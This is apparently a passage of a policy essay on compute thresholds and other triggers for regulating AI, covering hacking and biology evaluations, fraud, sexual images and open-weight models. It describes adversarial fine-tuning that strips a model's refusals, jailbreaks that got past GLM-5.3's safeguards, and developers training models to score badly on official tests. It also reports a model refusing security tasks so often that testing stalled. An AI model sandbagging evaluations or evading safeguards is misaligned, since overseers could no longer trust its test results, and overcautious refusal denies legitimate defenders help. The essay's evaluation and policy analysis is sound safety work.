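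Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but none of these links is reliable. They conclude that crossing a compute threshold should mostly trigger less burdensome duties, such as notifying the regulator and running tests.

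The EU already uses a rough measure like this for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it poses, although having many users doesn't make a platform harmful. Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules shouldn't depend on training compute. Criminal law, for instance, should apply to a fraudster whichever model he uses.

### Objections from Hooker and Ball

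Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

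The gap between those two models is smaller in compute. Falcon's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly five times what the small Llama took. More importantly, defenders of thresholds can accept that small models overtake older large ones, because they claim only that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. Hooker's examples show small models catching up with earlier large ones, which is consistent with that claim.

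Hooker's doubts about prediction are harder to answer. Researchers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting when it will gain a particular ability. Hooker therefore sees no scientific reason to set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP instead of elsewhere. The European Commission, quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), justifies its 10^25 threshold by saying that people don't yet understand models above it well enough and that these models could pose systemic risks. That is a reason to test the newest models, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^25. It also applies less and less to a model like GPT-4, which people have been studying for more than three years.

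Part of Hooker's critique is out of date. When it was written, no released model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and Hooker worried that thresholds could become decorative. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 has since exceeded that level.

Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, adds that thresholds could draw people and money away from addressing harms that are already happening. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set. But the concern is reasonable, because governments have few technical staff.

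In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to get the same results with less compute. Some banking rules also apply only above a certain size, but banks generally want to grow anyway. Developers already want to use less compute because it is a cost, and one that gets under the threshold this way has an equally capable model without the extra duties.

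Heim and Koessler reply that a developer can't just use less compute, because with the same methods it would get a less capable model. The threshold probably gives the richest developers little extra incentive to find better methods, since their training runs are so expensive that greater efficiency is worth a lot with or without regulation. A developer can also spend the savings on a more capable model, and xAI evidently preferred to cross the threshold. The incentive could matter more to a company whose next model would be just above it.

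Ball's argument about how the threshold should change over time is more serious. A fixed threshold gradually covers much of the industry, but if regulators raise it as the frontier moves, it covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach abilities that regulators once thought worth testing for. The Transformer essay avoids this problem by discussing only how to notice a dangerous ability when it first appears.

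### The jump in April 2026

Hacking is the clearest test so far of whether new dangers appear first in frontier models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models two years before the evaluation could barely complete beginners' tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

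A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking ability, measured by the length of the tasks they could complete, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that faster trend.

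Both sides can cite this. Hooker was right that people are bad at predicting what new models will be able to do, which is also a good reason to test those models before release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its models' training compute, so we can't tell how much of the jump came from compute and how much from better methods.

Early testing did give defenders some time. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies. Logan Graham, who leads this work at Anthropic, said the companies used it to find an estimated "many thousands" of serious software flaws in a few weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. The US government also reacted. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House, after spending its first year dismantling Biden-era safety rules, was considering a formal role in vetting new models.

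Compute thresholds seem to have had little to do with these responses. Anthropic chose to restrict the model, AISI tests models through voluntary arrangements with developers, and the executive order that followed in June selects models by their hacking scores. The episode is therefore good evidence for testing frontier models but weaker evidence for using compute to choose which ones to test.

Restricting Mythos Preview also achieved less than it might have, because OpenAI released a comparable model within weeks. In mid-May, Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. He also pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well, though it needed more scaffolding (guidance and structure from the user).

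The security company XBOW similarly found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, but that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

These results suggest that experts depend less on the best model than novices do. An expert can plan the work, check the results and try several approaches with a cheaper model. A novice, like the attacker who broke into 14 companies by giving Claude vague instructions, needs a model that can do most of this by itself.

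Some work was also still too hard for cheaper models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July, while the leading American models averaged about 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

Biological weapons are a standard example in arguments for frontier thresholds, but the evidence about them is much thinner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. A random half could use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests,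 while the other half had only the internet.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69 percent compared with 55 percent), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

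The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A moderate benefit is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely for novices using those models.

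Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because skilled users or better tools might get more out of the models. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which a real attacker would find much harder to get.

AI helped far more with biology problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems such as troubleshooting virus experiments. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. About 90 percent of participants had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

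The two studies used many of the same models, so their results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. A chatbot can correctly tell a novice why an experiment failed, and the novice can still contaminate the next batch of cells. Zhang and colleagues also mention Anthropic's trials, in which AI notably helped people with questions about acquiring biological weapons. That result contributed to Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, a model that participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use.

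Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so neither measures how much the stronger models of late 2026 could help. Their results may now be a better guide to commodity models than to frontier ones. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind in general ability, the best of them matched the mid-2025 frontier by about early 2026. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

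Specialised biology models also weaken the claim that new dangers appear in the largest models first. They generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for them. The 2023 American executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker points out that one model had already exceeded it about sixfold without appearing riskier than earlier ones. A developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

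### A million frauds or one catastrophe

Frontier models could warrant the strictest rules even if they had caused almost none of the harm on record. Expected harm is the damage an event would do multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI helps criminals commit a million frauds a year, each costing the victim $1,000, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe involving a frontier model would cost $10 trillion and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any given year. Its expected cost is $10 billion a year, ten times the cost of the frauds.

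These numbers are invented, and the ranking depends on the probability assigned to the catastrophe. If its yearly chance is 0.001 percent, its expected cost falls to $100 million, a tenth of the cost of the frauds.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected yearly cost | Compared with $1 billion of fraud | Chance of no catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $10 billion | ten times as much | 99.0 percent |
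| 0.01 percent | $1 billion | the same | 99.9 percent |
| 0.001 percent | $100 million | a tenth as much | 99.99 percent |

We can't tell from incident databases which row is right, because a decade without a catastrophe is likely in all three. Two people whose estimates differ a hundredfold would both expect to see none in that time. Tests of hacking ability and trials like Hong and colleagues' are more informative, but turning their results into a yearly probability still takes a lot of guesswork.

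A government choosing between rules also needs to know how much harm each would prevent. Suppose frontier rules would remove a fifth of the catastrophic risk and anti-fraud rules would prevent a tenth of the frauds. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the frontier rules would save an expected $2 billion a year, compared with $100 million for the anti-fraud rules. If the chance is 0.001 percent, the frontier rules would save only $20 million. They would also save less if much of the catastrophic risk came from models below the threshold.

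Dollar totals leave out much of the harm. The harm from sexual images of children can't sensibly be priced, and losing $1,000 can ruin one person and barely affect another. Governments can adopt both kinds of rule, so the comparison matters most if the two compete for the same staff and money, as Cohere fears they will.

### How much time early testing buys

AISI describes the capability lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. How much this helps depends on how long defenders need to act.

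Suppose that a new ability reaches open-weight models after L months and stays dangerous for T months, until defences catch up. If L is shorter than T, controls on frontier models can limit its misuse for this share of the dangerous period:

L ÷ T

If companies need a year to fix their software, a four-month lag gives them a third of the time they need. If the ability concerns biology and the defence is a new vaccine that takes five years, the same lag gives about 7 percent of the time needed. The one-year and five-year figures are only illustrations, but physical defences probably take longer than software updates.

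The lag has been short in hacking. By July, when Kimi K3 first completed The Last Ones, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Graham expected that within a year Mythos would look "quite dumb" next to newer models.

Even a few months' delay can help, because many users may install a fix before attackers get a model that can exploit the flaw. New abilities also keep appearing, so the best models will usually be able to do something dangerous that cheaper ones can't do yet. Testing the best models therefore remains useful even though each ability spreads quickly.

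But a short lag weakens any rule that applies only at the frontier. Once an ability is in a model that anyone can download, controls on frontier models do much less to prevent its misuse. Heim and Koessler say a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society doesn't adapt quickly enough. The European threshold already works partly this way, since it very probably covers Kimi K3, while the American one very probably doesn't.

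## Would lower or different thresholds catch this misuse?

Each proposed change would cover some models that today's thresholds miss, but usually not the ones behind everyday abuse. A compute threshold low enough to cover small image generators would also cover student projects. A trigger based on company size looks more useful because it could cover the largest developers' cheap hosted models. It would help only if the rule also addressed harms such as fraud and sexual images.

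Three models show how much each change would do:

- Stable Diffusion v1, a small open-weight image generator that took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train
- Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheap hosted model that the PROMPTSPY malware used

Google hasn't published Flash-Lite's training compute. The comparisons below assume that it is under 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini probably is.

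### A lower compute threshold

Lowering the American threshold to the European level would still leave out all three. The table shows how far it would have to fall to include them, and what a training run at each level would cost in Nvidia H100 time at $2 an hour, excluding staff and experiments.

| Threshold, FLOP | Cost of the chips | Models that it would newly cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, very probably Kimi K3 |
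| 10^24 | $1.4 million | Kimi K2, the Qwen model in LAMEHUG |
| 10^23 | $140,000 | Llama 3 8B |
| 10^22 | $14,000 | Stable Diffusion v1 |
| 10^20 | $140 | the voice generator in the earlier worked example |

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered the model used in the LAMEHUG attack, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. Developers have no reason to block requests for commands as ordinary as the ones LAMEHUG used.

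At a threshold of 10^22 operations, the law would cover university groups and hobbyists. If thorough testing costs $500,000 per model, as in the earlier example, that is about 35 times the cost of the training run. The operation count also varies for reasons that have little to do with danger. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains that a model that learns from images and audio as well as text can take more operations to train than one that learns from text alone.

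The number of harmless models a low threshold would include is hard to estimate. Kumar and Manning (2025) show in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that, among "notable" models in 2023, total training compute fell about tenfold for each tenfold drop in model size. That works out at roughly six to nine models in each tenfold range, which suggests that lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^22 would add about two dozen notable models a year. The full number would be far higher, because most small models meet none of the tests for being notable, such as having more than 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million.

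Even an unchanged threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26, they forecast 45 to 148, with a median of 81. They started from about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025, and Epoch AI found 33 a few months later.

Getting from 33 models to 165 would take about 38 new models a year, and even the bottom of the range would take 20. Developers released only about 14 a year between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2025. At that pace, the total would be a little over 50 now and about 80 by the end of 2028, so the forecast depends on releases speeding up. This is plausible, since training budgets have grown quickly and open-weight developers such as Moonshot AI are now training models above the threshold, but a count from mid-2025 can't confirm it. Newer counts will also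 rely more on guesswork, because several leading companies no longer publish training compute.

The number of models with legal duties may also differ from the forecast, because some of these models will never be on sale in Europe and some companies that modify other people's models may take on duties of their own.

Better training methods create the opposite problem, because models with dangerous abilities can fall below a fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take between 2.8 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later, and the lower figure is less than Stable Diffusion used. That range is too wide for legislators to write a sensible schedule for lowering the threshold.

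*Beyond Training* lists several ways for a developer to stay under a threshold without giving up much ability. Besides fine-tuning a model or using more computation when running it, a developer can reuse parts of existing models or expand a trained model instead of starting again.

### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft reportedly set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

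Sacks returned to the subject on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that rich companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

Sacks's objection is much weaker if the bill also had a financial test. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft bill as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language".

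If that translation kept both tests, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget could train a model with well over 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under the law. If it kept only the compute test, the law could cover a company with a $14 million training run, and Sacks would have a point about start-ups. The reports of his posts mention only the compute figure.

"Most of Silicon Valley" looks exaggerated in either case, at least for this decade. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models worldwide by the end of 2028, and large developers release several each. Most technology companies build on other companies' models rather than train their own at this scale, though a badly written rule on fine-tuning could still cover some of them.

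Sacks and other critics see regulatory capture here, with Anthropic benefiting from rules that burden its smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar charge in August by saying the company tried hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A high revenue test supports his answer, because it would put the duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

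Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises it for letting outside evaluators certify themselves and for requiring the government to win a court case before it could block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could bring such a case only over an imminent risk that was above California's limits of 50 people or $1 billion and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

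The dispute hardly touched on everyday misuse. These provisions would leave out romance scams and sexual images whichever compute figure Congress chose. Cimino accepted that the levels of harm probably needed another look, but lowering the $1 billion level to $100 million wouldn't cover the gang from the earlier example, because its $200 million came from thousands of separate frauds.

### Revenue, spending and users

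Besides protecting start-ups, a financial test could cover cheap hosted models, however little compute they took to train. This would happen if a law imposed duties on companies above a certain size and applied those duties to every model they offer. Google would then be responsible for Flash-Lite, and xAI would be responsible for Grok's image generator even if it is a small model separate from Grok 4.

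Anthropic's framework would require a covered developer to publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it serves to outsiders, including the cheap ones. These reports would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They could reveal that a cheap model is good at hacking, but they wouldn't have to mention that it can digitally undress people in photos. Adding sexual images and fraud to the required topics would close that gap for the largest companies.

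Revenue is also a poor guide to who causes this harm. The company behind a nudify service may have a dozen employees, and a volunteer who publishes an uncensored model may have no revenue at all. A large company that never has a serious misuse problem would still have to write the reports, although it could afford to. The exact threshold matters more for start-ups than for everyday misuse. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* earlier suggested about $100 million in revenue, a fifth of the later figure, but choosing one over the other would not have affected romance scams.

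Developers could avoid a financial test by putting a risky product in a separate company. California prevents this by counting affiliates' revenue. FPF notes that the first federal discussion draft applied a revenue test even to the basic category of "frontier developer", so the draft would have placed no duties on a small company that trained a very large model.

The number of users is a better test for nudify services. The 16 sites that San Francisco sued averaged about 2 million visits a month each. A threshold of 1 million visits a month would catch a typical one, along with many ordinary photo editors. Operators could avoid it by spreading their visitors across more web addresses, so the law would have to count visits to all the sites one owner runs.

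A threshold based on the number of users doesn't work for open-weight models. Their developers can count downloads, but one person can download a model a hundred times and another can share a single copy with a thousand people.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Regulators could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning study a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. They expect it to catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. That is a manageable number for a regulator, and a relative threshold would answer Sacks's complaint that a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies over time.

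However, setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would widen the coverage gap. If Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, were the largest model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and all three test cases would fall below it. With Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leading models, the threshold would be 10^26, the same as in current American law.

A moving threshold can also end a developer's duties for a model just as the model becomes cheap and common. If the largest training runs grow four- or fivefold a year, the threshold rises tenfold in about 17 to 20 months. Today's largest model would then be at the edge of coverage, and soon outside it. Legislators could prevent this by keeping a model covered for as long as its developer offers it. Otherwise, a developer could avoid some duties by delaying a model's release.

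Regulators would also need to know how much compute the largest training run used. Companies that don't publish this figure would have to report it confidentially, and each company's duties would then depend on a figure that a rival keeps secret.

### Models distilled from covered ones

The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered small models that inherit a large model's abilities through distillation, but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have excluded most of them. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, more than Kimi K2's entire training run used.

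Useful distillation can cost very little. Boizard and colleagues trained models with as few as 3 billion parameters on up to 1.3 million answers from a larger one. If each answer were 5,000 tokens long, going through them once would take:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.3 × 10^6 × 5,000) ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about $160 of chip time. Buying the answers would cost more, about $97,500 at $15 per million tokens, but the total would still be a fiftieth of the $5 million threshold.

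Of the test cases, such a rule would be most likely to cover Flash-Lite, because Google has said that it uses distillation for its smaller Gemini 2.5 models. Whether it did would depend on whether the larger model was above 10^26 FLOP and on how much Google spent, neither of which is public. The rule wouldn't cover Stable Diffusion, because its makers trained it on pictures and captions. It would also cover harmless models, such as an expensive customer-service model that a large company had distilled to save money.

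Removing the cost test would cover many more models, but regulators would struggle to find them. Somebody who distils a model without permission has good reason to hide it, and the best evidence is in the larger model's usage logs. Anthropic's framework would help by having developers report known distillation attacks to the government and to each other. A developer could also escape the law by distilling a model that is itself distilled, unless the law covered later generations.

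### Capability tests for every model

Testing every model for dangerous abilities would in principle cover the small specialised models that thresholds miss. Executive Order 14409 already takes this approach for hacking.

The cost of testing models depends on how thorough the test is. Testing the roughly 700,000 language models that were on Hugging Face in mid-2024 would cost $350 billion at $500,000 each, while a crude automated check at $10 each would cost $7 million. A regulator could use the crude check to choose models for closer study, but the check would miss abilities that appear only with good tools or many attempts. LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute should be the first filter. Anthropic's framework allows for adding a capability threshold later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

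Choosing a threshold score is harder. It can be done for hacking, because tests such as ExploitBench clearly separate the best models from weaker ones. A fraud test would separate models much less well, because small models can be almost as persuasive as large ones. A threshold low enough to catch the models that scammers can use would therefore catch most models that write fluent English.

Sexual images raise the same difficulty, since any good image editor can probably change someone's clothes. Regulators could instead test whether a product refuses to make such images. That test would have caught Grok without catching an equally capable editor that refuses. It would do little about open-weight models, because people can remove the refusals after the test.

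A developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests, or release one that scores just under the limit and let others fine-tune it. The second is hard to prevent because the developer may not intend it.

### A trigger for releasing the weights

Regulators could attach duties to publishing a model's weights, the reverse of the White House framework's reported exclusion of open models.

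With no size limit, the trigger would cover both Stable Diffusion and Kimi K2 if their developers released them today. It would also cover the 135-million-parameter model that was the most common one on unprotected Ollama servers, as well as thousands of compressed copies and research models. With a floor of 10^24 FLOP, it would still cover Kimi K2 but not Stable Diffusion, so it would again not cover the image generators that offenders prefer.

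The trigger fits child sexual abuse material better than any other harm discussed here, because offenders mostly make it with open image generators. The trigger fits the 25 reported attacks, frauds and campaigns much less well, since 17 of them involved only hosted models. It would not cover Flash-Lite or Grok.

Developers could avoid the rule by publishing from another country, and volunteers could upload a model anonymously. The rule also couldn't affect copies already circulating. For example, a law passed in 2027 wouldn't remove Stable Diffusion v1, released in 2022, from people's computers.

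### Duties tied to computation at the time of use

A customer's heavy use of a model could trigger duties instead, such as checking the customer's identity. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack can take up to 100 million tokens. Running that many through Kimi K2 takes:

2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP

A trigger at 5 × 10^18 operations a day would flag this attacker. It would also flag a software company whose 1,000 programmers each use 100,000 tokens a day, which adds up to the same total. A scammer who generates 1,000 messages of 100 tokens each would use a thousandth as much and would not be flagged. Puri's comparison with ordinary workloads supports a similar conclusion.

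*Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. That is encouraging for Flash-Lite, which is available only through Google's service. But that finding applies to major commercial providers, and *Beyond Training* judges none of the 20 adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. It also warns that providers would have to apply identity checks to huge numbers of small requests, whereas the customers who rent computers for training are few and easy to identify.

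The rule would be mostly ineffective for open-weight models. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Stable Diffusion runs on one ordinary graphics card, and no provider counts the operations. An offender using a hosted model could split the work among several accounts or use stolen keys, as ShinyHunters affiliates did.

### How the three cases come out

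The table applies each change separately. "Yes" means a developer or provider would have some duty if it released or offered the model today.

| Change | Stable Diffusion v1 | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | no | no | no (assumed) |
| Threshold of 10^24 FLOP | no | yes | unknown |
| Threshold of 10^22 FLOP | yes | yes | almost certainly |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | no | no | no |
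| Distilled from a frontier model for over $5 million | no | probably not | possibly |
| High score on a hacking test | no | probably not | probably not |
| Company's revenue or spending, covering all its models | probably not | depends on Moonshot AI's finances | yes |
| Number of users | not for downloaded copies | only on hosted services | yes |
| Release of the weights, with no size limit | yes | yes | no |
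| Computation at the time of use | only through a host | only through a host | yes, for heavy users |

Combining a company-size trigger with a weight-release trigger would cover all three without setting the compute threshold at 10^22. The release trigger would still need an exemption for the many tiny, harmless open models, but basing it on size would tend to exempt image and voice generators too.

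### Lawful and unlawful users of the same model

A threshold determines which models or companies have duties, but it can't distinguish between users of the same model. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 850 million weekly users used it for fraud. That would be 85,000 fraudsters using the same models as everyone else. Moving those models above or below a threshold wouldn't change the number of fraudsters or other users.

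The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but many harmful ones look ordinary, as the Cambodian scammers' translations and the supposed security tests did.

A threshold on the model also leaves out companies that only host or adapt it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California and New York laws put duties only on developers, while an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have also covered companies that supply computing power. Under a developer-only law, a nudify service that pays for someone else's image generator would have no duties, whatever the compute threshold.

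Consent is especially hard for a model to judge. A woman may upload her photo and ask an image editor to show her in a swimsuit before she buys it, and a stranger may upload the same photo with the same request. The editor could tell the two apart only if it had information about the person asking.

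## Where else could evaluations and controls be placed?

Controls can usually be placed at several companies: the developer, the site that distributes the model, the service that runs it, and the social network, bank or phone company that the offender uses to reach the victim. Controls at this last group work whichever model the offender chose, so they best suit fraud and sexual images. Controls on developers matter more for hacking and weapons, where the model's abilities limit what an offender can do. Hardly anyone has measured how much harm any of these controls prevents.

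### Worst-case tests before an open release

Developers often test how frequently a model refuses harmful requests. For an open-weight model, this is a poor measure of what determined attackers could do, because they can remove the refusals and then train the model further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers did both to gpt-oss-120b before its release. The model was the larger of two open-weight models that the company released in August 2025.

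They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but knew how to retrain one and could spend millions of dollars on computing. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, which reduced its general ability only slightly. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, having it practise searching the web and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

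The biology version improved a lot, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on three of four internal tests, and about as well as o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. The hacking version barely improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early, and had little to do with security.

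According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions of gpt-oss did not reach its "High" capability level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This is a much better test of an open model than counting refusals, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and didn't restore the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

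The test covered only severe harm from biology and hacking. PromptLock, the ransomware prototype described earlier, used the smaller gpt-oss model within weeks of the model's release. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because a model can write simple ransomware without being "High" in cybersecurity. A worst-case test for fraud or sexual images would need its own tasks, and most capable models would probably fail it.

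Comparing each new model with those already available can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If every release scores three points higher than the last, no single increase looks large, but the tenth release is 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider a model's absolute level of risk too.

Cost will limit who runs such tests. A company that spends $14 million on chips for a training run can probably afford a seven-figure test, but the maker of a small image generator can't. For far less money, smaller developers could do just the first step, which is to remove the model's refusals and see what it will then do.

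### Testing old models again

A model's test results go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because tools improve and computing gets cheaper. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve three quarters of the professional-level security puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought needing that many attempts would deter someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching published code for flaws. As attempts get cheaper, more people can afford to search code this way.

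Automated tests are inexpensive to repeat. At the developer's prices, ten attempts by GLM-5.2 at one of AISI's simulated networks would cost about $460. Testing ten popular open models this way twice a year would cost roughly $9,200, plus staff salaries. Biology tests would cost much more if they meant repeating a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues'.

If an old hosted model gets a bad evaluation result, its provider can still add safeguards or withdraw it. An open model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, but defenders can learn from the result which kinds of attack have become cheap, and the developer can learn what to expect from its next release.

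### What open models refuse

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

Neither result is clearly good. Security staff and biologists have legitimate reasons to ask for help with many such tasks, so a model that refuses them all is less useful for defence. To avoid this difficulty, CAISI's own hacking test used 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI made the requests plainly at first, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, and scored how much relevant detail the answers contained. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone hosting the model privately would, and the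 American models with their public safeguards. This is the right comparison for assessing an offender's choice between a private model and a hosted one.

The next version, GLM-5.3, came with more protection. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for a competitor, but the difference is large enough that their finding is hard to dismiss.

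Terrorism is a useful addition to these tests because much of it involves neither hacking nor weapons of mass destruction. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each model answered each question once, with no jailbreak or follow-up.

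About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. The models refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives but answered about two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning and autonomous operations. In 15 percent of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it in full.

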